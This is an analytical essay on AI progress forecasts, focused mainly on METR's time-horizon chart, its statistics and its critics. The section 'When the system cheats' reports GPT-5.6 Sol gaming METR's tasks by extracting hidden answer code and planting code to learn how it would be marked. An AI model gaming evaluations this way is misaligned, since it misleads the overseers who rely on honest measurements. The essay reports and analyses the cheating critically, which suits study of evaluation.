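The defence works if the automated-researcher label belongs somewhere on the line. If an automated researcher needs five powers of ten more effective compute than GPT-4, AI reaches that level between mid-2026 and late 2029, the fast and slow ends of Aschenbrenner's range. If it needs eight, the range is mid-2028 to late 2033. Misplacing the label by a factor of a thousand therefore shifts the date by two to four years. But if more effective compute doesn't by itself produce a researcher, no date on the line is right.

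Aschenbrenner had replies to much of this. He said people had repeatedly and wrongly predicted that progress was about to stall. He expected further gains, not shown on his graph, from letting models use computers and work longer on a problem. He also named the conditions his trend depended on, as Popper would have wanted. He argued that spending, specialised chips and the number of researchers could each make a large, one-time jump this decade, so progress would probably slow in the 2030s if AI had not transformed the world by then. He also warned that developers were running out of internet text, which made his forecast less certain.

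### Choices that make a chart persuasive

Both charts involve choices that a reader might not notice. None of them is wrong in itself.

| Choice | How it can mislead | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Which points count | The author keeps the events or models that lie near the line | A rule fixed beforehand selects them, and the author shows the rest |
| Which scale | Two logarithmic axes make almost any steady thinning of the past look straight | Growth multiplies, time runs on an ordinary axis, and readers can see what a small miss means |
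| Where the series starts | An early slow period or a recent fast one changes the slope | The start marks a real change in the cause, or other starts give similar results |
| How far the line runs on | A solid line makes a guess look like a measurement | The extension is shorter than the record, looks different from the data, and has named conditions |
| Which label marks the threshold | A familiar word turns a quantity into a human ability | Somebody has tested the link between the two, below and near the threshold |
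| Whether to draw the uncertainty | A single line gives a single date | The author draws a range that covers the slope and the label as well as the scatter |

The choice of starting point can greatly change a trend line's forecast. Aschenbrenner's figures for the computing used in training are about 4 × 10^21 operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and, taking a middle value, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. A line from GPT-2 to GPT-4 rises by 0.9 powers of ten a year, which implies growth of about 4,000 times over four more years. A line from GPT-3 to GPT-4 rises by about 0.66 powers of ten a year, which implies about 450 times. Aschenbrenner expected between 100 and 1,000 times, so he did not pick the steepest line available.

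Extrapolators can fairly say that their critics also choose how to present the data. A sceptic can plot the same data on a linear axis, where the early years look flat, or start the series just before a pause. Both sides can address this by publishing their data so that other people can redraw the chart. A forecast that holds under most reasonable redrawings deserves more trust than one that depends on a single version, though redrawing doesn't help with an untested label.

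### Is accelerating growth an extraordinary claim?

Thorstad's objection applies to the growth itself, however well somebody plots it. According to a forum post that summarises his Global Priorities Institute paper, he takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that machines will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until they far surpass people. He calls this an extraordinary claim and thinks we should consider it very unlikely until someone provides correspondingly strong evidence.

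Harris gives several reasons to expect growth to slow, one of which is that good ideas get harder to find. By one estimate he cites, the productivity of research on chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because companies spent far more on research. Even a small decline adds up when a machine improves itself many times. If each round of improvement yields 5 per cent less than the one before, the gain per round halves after about fourteen rounds, and the total never exceeds twenty times the first gain.

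Another reason is that the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI could do nine tenths of a research project instantly but the remaining tenth was an experiment that nobody could speed up, the project would go only ten times faster.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Researchers who studied chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction found that exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains.

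Aschenbrenner's graph has the same relationship built in, since each step up the school ages takes many times more effective compute. He and Thorstad agree on this relationship. Aschenbrenner thinks inputs will keep multiplying long enough for AI to reach the level of a researcher, after which automated researchers will take over the work of improving AI. Thorstad doubts that automated researchers could keep growth accelerating.

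In comments on Harris's summary, one reader cited economic models in which growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, if AI can replace human workers and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later accused Yudkowsky and Soares of making untestable claims, had made this argument in 2023. Thorstad replied that his paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy. He also pointed out that growth of 10 per cent a year, which China managed in the 2000s, is exponential and therefore not accelerating.

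Others questioned whether acceleration is extraordinary. Some analyses of the world economy over thousands of years, including one by David Roodman in 2020, suggest that its growth rate has risen over time, so more acceleration would continue an old pattern. Thorstad thinks calling acceleration the norm is misleading, because the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen was exponential.

How extraordinary a claim is depends on what we compare it with, as with Andreessen's use of the same principle. An intelligence explosion looks very unusual next to the history of computer chess, but less so next to the last ten thousand years of economic history. The objection is strongest against people who expect a superexponential curve. Someone who predicts only that a constant doubling time will last five more years is describing a kind of growth that chips sustained for half a century.

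### The argument from history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini trace the habit of extrapolating technological change back to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His figures for coal may have been excellent, but he could not predict from them how thought would develop.

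Fisher and Severini think modern forecasts rely on a similar step. They argue that believing AGI is near requires assuming that the historical process stays much the same over long periods and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Measurements of today's systems can't establish either assumption. They cite evidence that research productivity across the economy halves about every thirteen years, and they describe three possible worlds. In the first, obstacles grow faster than innovations and progress stagnates. In the second, both grow at the same rate. In the third, innovations grow faster and progress accelerates. A trend line that fits past data well could occur in any of the three.

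Extrapolators can answer that extending a few years of measurements by a few more assumes only that the next few years will resemble the last few, which doesn't require a theory of all history. This answer is good for short forecasts and weaker for longer ones, and it doesn't help Kurzweil, whose theory covers the whole history of the universe.

The sceptics' curves rest on assumptions about history too. Modis believes that anything subject to competition eventually levels off along a sigmoid, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one for an exponential. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. In 2005 Modis fitted a sigmoid to the spread of the internet and estimated that the share of people online would settle at about 72 per cent, though he said the figure was only notional. In the United States the share is now about 92 per cent and still rising.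 Modis was right that it has a ceiling, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent, but his estimate was too low.

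## What the vertical axis measures

The vertical axis of METR's chart has a unit, unlike Aschenbrenner's school ages. It measures human work in seconds, minutes and hours. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up.

The axis shows the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. A system with a time horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

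### How METR makes a point

METR starts with a set of tasks, 228 in the current version. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security, and each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical post in Gary Marcus's newsletter, describes one task, which is to write software that matches payments arriving from different time zones in different currencies without processing any twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long.

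METR then pays professionals to do the same tasks and times them, usually getting about four attempts at each. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. The payment software took people 23 hours and 37 minutes.

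For 29 per cent of the tasks, or about 66, METR has no valid measured time, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Thomas Kwa of METR, a lead author on the 2025 paper, says most of the longer tasks are in this group. The top of the axis therefore depends heavily on experts' judgement.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why METR measured task length in human time. AI systems seemed to fail more from trouble stringing many steps together than from a lack of skill at single steps, and longer tasks have more steps. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes will finish a ten-step job about 90 per cent of the time, but a 69-step job only about half the time.

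Next, METR has an AI system attempt every task, usually six to eight times, and fits a curve to the passes and failures. Alexander Barry of METR set out the formula in March 2026, and it simplifies to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human. METR fits *h* and β separately to each system's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

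For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is 11 hours and 59 minutes. Barry's figures also imply that it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes, which makes β roughly 0.6. For a four-hour task, *t*/*h* is a third, and a third to the power of 0.6 is 0.52, so the chance of success is 1/1.52, or 66 per cent. The table gives the formula's results for tasks of other lengths.

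| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The last row goes beyond the data, because no task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours.

METR plots *h* against the system's release date, with human time on a logarithmic axis, and that makes one point on the chart.

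The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, though people often read it as the length of time the system can work alone. Systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than a person would. The 50 per cent success rate applies across tasks of similar length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

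### Whether equal distances are equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's data, using all 228 tasks and 26 systems. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Nguyen and Fithian treated the AI systems as pupils and the tasks as questions. They estimated how hard each task was for the systems, then fitted a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty.

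The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes two minutes. In this region, a small improvement in ability therefore lengthens the time horizon much more than it would elsewhere.

Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. The problem mostly affects systems from the era of GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes. For six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ substantially from the standard ones, and some fall outside METR's own error bars.

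To check that their curve was better and not merely more flexible, they divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their version beat the straight-line version on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from those six systems, though, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to rule out chance.

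Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. The method doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, so it doesn't force the points into a line. Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite, and for the strongest systems their curves nearly match METR's.

They then plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours. Once rescaled, the plot almost exactly matched METR's chart. METR's points may therefore be a good measure of each system's skill at this kind of work, even where the hours assigned to them are misleading.

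Anyone who extends the trend line past the longest tasks assumes that the conversion from time to difficulty stays straight there too. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect that. If there is another flat stretch between, say, a week and a month, time horizons could jump from one to the other with little improvement in the systems. If the curve gets steeper instead, the trend could stall while the systems keep improving.

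### A checklist for the measure

Whether a measurement captures the quality that people take it to stand for is called its construct validity. A bathroom scale measures weight very well, but it would be a poor measure of health. Nguyen and Fithian suggest five questions for anyone who wants to measure AI ability in human time or some other familiar unit:

- Are the tasks representative of real ones, so that solving them shows the ability in question?
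- Can one number for each system's ability and one for each task's difficulty describe the results well?
- Does the unit have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks, and did somebody measure it well?
- Does it predict how hard a task is for AI systems?
- Does the same difference in the unit mean the same difference in difficulty all the way along the scale?

Their analysis is about the last two, and they assume good answers to the others. Human time predicts difficulty well on software tasks, except in the flat stretch, but it often doesn't elsewhere. METR found only a weak relationship for tasks that involve understanding video, and a team that studied a broad range of economically useful work found the same. Most of METR's critics have focused on whether the tasks are realistic and whether the human times are right.

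### Whose hours they are

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human times are so unreliable that nobody can learn anything from the chart. For the largest group of tasks, METR's staff recruited 140 engineers, mostly through their own professional contacts. Each task had about three successful attempts, many by the same people. The engineers earned between $50 and $100 an hour plus bonuses, and only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. Witkin points out that most of the engineers would have made more by working slowly.

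He also found evidence in METR's paper that the times are too long. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own software, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the testers.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but its staff have addressed many of these points elsewhere. The web page for the chart says that the human times are probably overestimates compared with professionals doing equivalent work in their usual jobs. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. On that definition, the gap between the testers and METR's engineers isn't an error, because the engineers already knew the software. The gap still matters a great deal to an employer who wants to know whether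 a system can replace an experienced employee.

Some of METR's choices also push the times down. Kwa notes that METR ignored attempts in which the tester gave up or failed, and that counting them would make the tasks look longer.

Defenders of the chart usually argue that if all the times are wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, because everyone takes a few seconds over the shortest tasks, while an expert might finish the longest ones in a fraction of the measured time.

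A rough calculation shows how much errors in METR's task times could matter. Suppose time horizons have grown ten-thousandfold, or 13.3 doublings, at a rate of one every seven months. Suppose also that METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and 18 times too long for the longest, which is the worst figure in METR's comparison. Real growth over the same period would then be about 560-fold, or 9.1 doublings. That is still exponential growth, with a doubling every ten months instead of every seven.

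The predicted dates change much more. Starting from a time horizon of five hours, a system needs about five doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, which takes three years at METR's rate. With the corrected figures, the starting point is 17 minutes, and reaching a working month takes nine doublings and nearly eight years. Witkin's critique therefore does little to weaken the claim that AI systems are improving exponentially on these tasks, but it could greatly weaken a forecast of when they will match an expert on a month-long project.

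Witkin also worries that some tasks have solutions on the internet, which AI systems may have memorised. Barry counted 34 publicly available tasks in the current suite and recalculated the time horizons without them. Most changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of these tasks, and Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

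### Whether the tasks resemble real work

In January 2026 Kwa published a list of the chart's limits because he thought many people overstated its precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't support. One limit is that time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a system operates a computer by looking at the screen. A system with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on those tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

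All of METR's tasks are also self-contained. A system gets the instructions, works alone and submits an answer, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. The tasks need little background knowledge, and a program has to be able to mark them, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of judgement. Kwa mentions that companies train their systems extensively on problems that a program can mark, so it is hard to build such a test without overestimating how well the systems will do at work.

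METR's researchers had tried to measure this themselves by scoring each task that takes a minute or longer for "messiness", meaning the ways in which hard real-world jobs differ from tidy test problems. Witkin points out that none of the systems in the original paper succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half of these tasks, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result. His complaint about the level of the line is fair, but the paper came out in March 2025, and a low success rate in one year is little evidence of how fast the rate is rising.

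Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have begun to publish on how their employees use AI at work. He argues that the longest tasks the systems can handle there are much shorter than forecasts from METR's chart imply. He also says that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Employees choose which jobs to hand over, and they may choose harder ones as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every system the same tasks, but those aren't the tasks people do in offices.

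### How far a single point can move

Each point has wide error bars. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. METR calculated the range by recomputing the result many times with randomly chosen versions of the task list. The range therefore reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks but, as Witkin noticed, not uncertainty about the human times.

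Barry tested how METR's time horizon estimates change under other reasonable choices. He focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to those choices.

| How METR could calculate it | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
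| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because improving the system's score shortened its time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a very easy task, and METR's formula can fit such failures only with a curve that slopes gently everywhere. On a gentle curve, the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. When Barry replaced the failures with successes, the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

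Barry estimates that 80 per cent of individual testers' times are within a factor of about three of the true value, and that 80 per cent of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times in a list of noisy estimates are likely to be too high, so he expects that correcting them would shorten the longest time horizons. The size of the correction is uncertain, and he could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60 per cent reduction.

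Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published error bars, and most lower the recent points. The lowest figure in the table is less than half the highest, a difference of a little over one doubling. An error of that size in one point is small when fitting a line to six years of growth, but it could account for all of an apparent upward bend in the last three points.

### When the system cheats

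In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed how METR would mark the final one.

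Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours under another scoring method. Neither of the first two methods is obviously right. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the system's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating, but copying an answer doesn't show that it could have worked it out.

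The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, as they have recently, this scoring decision changes the result as much as a year and a half of progress would. The two higher readings are far beyond the longest task in the suite, so they depend almost entirely on the curve shape METR chose.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. That September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

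METR published an updated chart on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks make it possible to measure systems that have outgrown the old suite, but the human times are harder to check because few people will spend several weeks on a test.

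### An index without a unit

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item-response theory, but it combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into a single score. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Epoch can include very different kinds of tests because it doesn't tie the score to anything outside them, such as human time, but this makes the score harder to interpret.

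The scores have no natural zero or unit. Epoch could add 100 to every score or double them all, and the index would fit the results equally well. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way, but they are tied to fixed points that people already understood, such as the freezing and boiling of water. Nobody has found equivalent points for AI ability. A ten-point rise might mean that a model is a much better research assistant or only that it is better at exams, and finding out which requires checking the individual tests.

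An index can still be useful for comparing rates of progress. In November 2026 METR reported on the pace of development at Anthropic, using an index of benchmarks that Anthropic relies on. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Ten extra points might also represent a larger improvement at the top of the scale than at the bottom, in which case a steady rise in the index would hide an acceleration.

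Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks no existing chart can settle questions such as whether AI is improving exponentially or has hit a wall. That would require a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. He argues that every available measure is of something related to AI ability but not identical to it, and that the relationship between the two may be badly distorted. We can usually trust how these measures rank AI systems, but not the size of the gaps between them.

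His argument is strongest against claims about AI ability in general. The claim that time horizons on METR's tasks have doubled every few months is only about minutes, which have a fixed size. It doesn't follow that ability has doubled, because Nguyen and Fithian have shown that a doubling between 2 and 30 minutes adds much less ability than a doubling elsewhere.

### Nothing on the axis stands for superintelligence

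METR places tasks on the axis by how long they take people, so a problem that nobody can solve has no place on it. Yet solving such problems is much of what would set a superintelligence apart. METR could ask experts to guess how long a team would need, but nobody could check the guess. METR also requires each task to be a single piece of work that can't be split among many people. By its rules, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

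The meaning of the scale becomes unclear well before that point. Kwa says a time horizon of three years could mean that a system can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no help. He thinks there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that require a system to interact with a person over several exchanges.

Kwa also sees a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since no job would be too long for it. This is one reason some forecasters fit superexponential curves to the points. If the argument is right, a machine that matched people at everything and one that far exceeded them would both have an infinite time horizon, so the chart couldn't distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

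METR's time horizon also doesn't measure how quickly a system finishes a task. Two systems with the same time horizon could differ a thousandfold in speed, and people might reasonably call only the faster one superhuman.

Forecasters choose a horizon, such as a month of skilled work, and argue that a system reaching it could take over enough AI research to start Good's intelligence explosion. Extending the chart's trend gives a date for the month-long horizon, but the rest of the argument depends on whether AI research is mostly the kind of work that METR's tasks represent.

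According to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of its own researchers' job, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and later systems may do better at both. But choosing what to investigate and judging arguments are central to research, and a system could reach a very long time horizon in software without being able to do either.

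## Whether the data can choose between curves

Anyone who extends METR's chart past its last point has to choose a curve. If an exponential, a superexponential and a sigmoid all fit the existing points, the forecast depends on which one the forecaster prefers.

### Four shapes through the same points

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results for systems up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Like Nguyen and Fithian, he used item-response theory to estimate each system's ability, then assumed that ability follows a particular curve over time. In the linear version, ability rises by the same amount every year, so the time horizon grows exponentially. In the quadratic version, ability rises faster over time. Under a power law, its growth can speed up or slow down, depending on the exponent, and under a saturating curve, ability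 levels off at a ceiling.

All four versions fit the data about equally well. Moss compared their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). Lower is better, and all four scored about 0.067. Their forecasts differed widely. The table gives the average date at which each version reaches time horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95 per cent ranges.

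| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss used 125 years as a possible threshold for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over programming from people. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 250,000 hours, or about thirteen doublings beyond the longest task in METR's suite.

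Each range in the table holds only if its curve has the right shape. The linear curve alone gives a range of a little over two years for the 125-year date. The three growing curves together cover more than five years, and under the saturating curve the date may never come. Moss also thinks every range is too narrow, because he treated METR's human times as exact.

The fit scores can't show which curve to trust, because they don't measure how well a curve predicts later systems. In the main comparison, Moss hid one result at a time and measured how well the rest predicted it. A curve can fill such gaps perfectly and still go wrong after the last point. When Barry compared formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), he hid families of similar tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian did much the same. None of them hid the newest systems to see which curve would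 have predicted them.

The choice of curve changes the forecast dates more than a large error in the level does. Moss also argued that METR's figures for 80 per cent reliability were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones pull the success rate down. Kwa disputed this, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that put the figures at about twice METR's. In Moss's tables, his two definitions of 80 per cent reliability give figures that differ about tenfold, but switching between them moves the 125-year date by 20 months on the linear fit and 10 on the quadratic. On the stricter definition, switching from the linear fit to the quadratic moves it by 44 months.

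### A singularity date that the data can't inform

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. He assigned a prior probability to each possible date and then updated it with METR's results, but the probabilities barely changed.

The probabilities hardly changed, so METR's results must have been about equally likely under all the singularity dates he considered plausible, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 between any two of them.

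Suppose two curves both double every 4.3 months in mid-2024, the rate from Moss's linear fit, but one reaches infinity at the start of 2030 and the other at the start of 2040. Between the start of 2023 and the start of 2026, they stay within a factor of 1.4 of each other. That is smaller than METR's error bars for a single system, which have usually been about a factor of two each way. By the start of 2029, the first curve is more than 2,500 times higher than the second.

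Anyone who gets a singularity date from such a fit is mostly getting back the date they put in. A sceptic who started with 2100 would also have ended up with roughly 2100, so the fit isn't evidence against a singularity either.

### Longer records and other measures

Kwa suggested in a comment on Moss's post that older data would help. METR has measurements back to GPT-2 in 2019, and he guessed that only the linear version and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole series well. A curve that bends sharply upwards after 2023 has to be fairly flat before then, which would put GPT-2 well above METR's estimate of a few seconds at most.

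Moss then refitted all four curves to the full series. Their Brier scores were still close, at about 0.064, and all of them fit poorly around a visible bend in mid-2024. He thought the older systems might not belong in the forecast. More years of data help narrow the choice of curve only if the same process produced the early and late data.

The bend also appears in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current task suite. The third column extends each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes on that suite.

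| Period used | Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) reached |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

This pattern could come from a superexponential, from an exponential that switched once to a faster rate when companies began training models to reason at length, or from a burst of fast progress that is about to end. These explanations imply very different forecasts for 2028.

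The best-fitting curve can also depend on which measure is plotted. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used Akaike weights to compare an exponential with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The weights add up to 1 and are higher for curves that fit closely with fewer parameters. On METR's time horizon, the exponential got 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45. The post also defined a new measure, the task length up to which a system is more reliable than METR's human testers. On that measure, the hyperbola got 0.99.

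That result is less decisive than it looks because the new measure is very unstable. It depends on where the system's success curve crosses the testers', and when the curves are almost parallel, a tiny change moves the crossing a long way. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 440 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days later, scored 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. If the testers had succeeded at half of the longest tasks instead of the 22 per cent that METR's fit implies, Opus 4.5 would have scored 36 minutes. The post warned against taking the 444 billion literally and said that its weights depended heavily on which systems it included.

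### A sigmoid that had already turned

METR considered a sigmoid for its own chart and rejected it. METR explains on the chart's web page that growth had shown no sign of slowing, and that when only the early part of a sigmoid is visible, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

Suppose two sigmoids both stand at 12 hours today and grew at the same rate in their early years. One levels off at 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, and the other at 10,000 hours, or five working years. Their past values never differ by more than 14 per cent.

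Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed the claim that there was no sign of slowing. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 systems that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per day starts to fall, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential.

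The comparison is unfair because the two fits minimised different errors. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so mistaking two seconds for four counts as much as mistaking two hours for four. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, so the same proportional error matters far more for GPT-5 than for GPT-2. They then scored both curves in minutes.

A rough refit of both formulas to METR's original measurements shows the effect. Neither fit used the last three systems in the table, and METR measured the last two with its newer suite.

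| System | METR's reading | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min | under 30 s |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 10 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | 2 h 10 min | 2 h 50 min |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 50 min |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 2 h 55 min | 3 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 16 h or more | 3 h 35 min | 3 h 15 min |

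Each curve fits better on the scale its makers chose. In minutes, the exponential misses GPT-5 by about 46, which adds more than 2,000 to the sum of squared errors, while the sigmoid misses GPT-4 by about five, which adds about 26. In doublings, the exponential's miss is about 0.6 and the sigmoid's is more than three.

Both errors are also in-sample, meaning each curve was judged on the same points used to fit it. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged both the in-sample problem and the mismatch of scales, and called the comparison "not fair".

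Nearly all of the exponential's large error came from the four newest systems. The curve underestimated all four, so the error wasn't a sign of slowing either. Progress in 2025 was faster than METR's long-run trend, and the sigmoid fitted better because it was steeper over that period.

### Testing the sigmoid's ceiling

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which for this curve is 6 June. On METR's original figures, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. That implies a time horizon of about 103 minutes on 6 June and a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours.

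METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which is not among Ge and colleagues' 15 systems, was 40 per cent above the sigmoid's ceiling. METR announced it on 19 December 2025 in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, below the ceiling, so this one result could not rule the sigmoid out.

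The later measurements are harder to reconcile with the ceiling. Opus 4.6's time horizon was 3.5 times the ceiling, and Mythos Preview's was more than 4.5 times. But METR had changed its tasks by then. Moving from 170 tasks to 228 raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 by 55 per cent, o3 by 29 per cent and Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent. Interpolating between the new figures for o3 and GPT-5, with the same turning point, gives a ceiling of about five and a half hours.

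Opus 4.5, at 5 hours and 20 minutes, falls just below this revised ceiling of five and a half hours. Opus 4.6's standard reading is more than double the ceiling, and leaving out the public tasks still gives 7 hours and 11 minutes, though Barry could not rule out errors in the human times large enough to bring the standard reading below the ceiling. Mythos Preview's reading of 16 hours is about three times the ceiling. METR calls its readings in that range unreliable, but this one is still difficult to reconcile with the ceiling.

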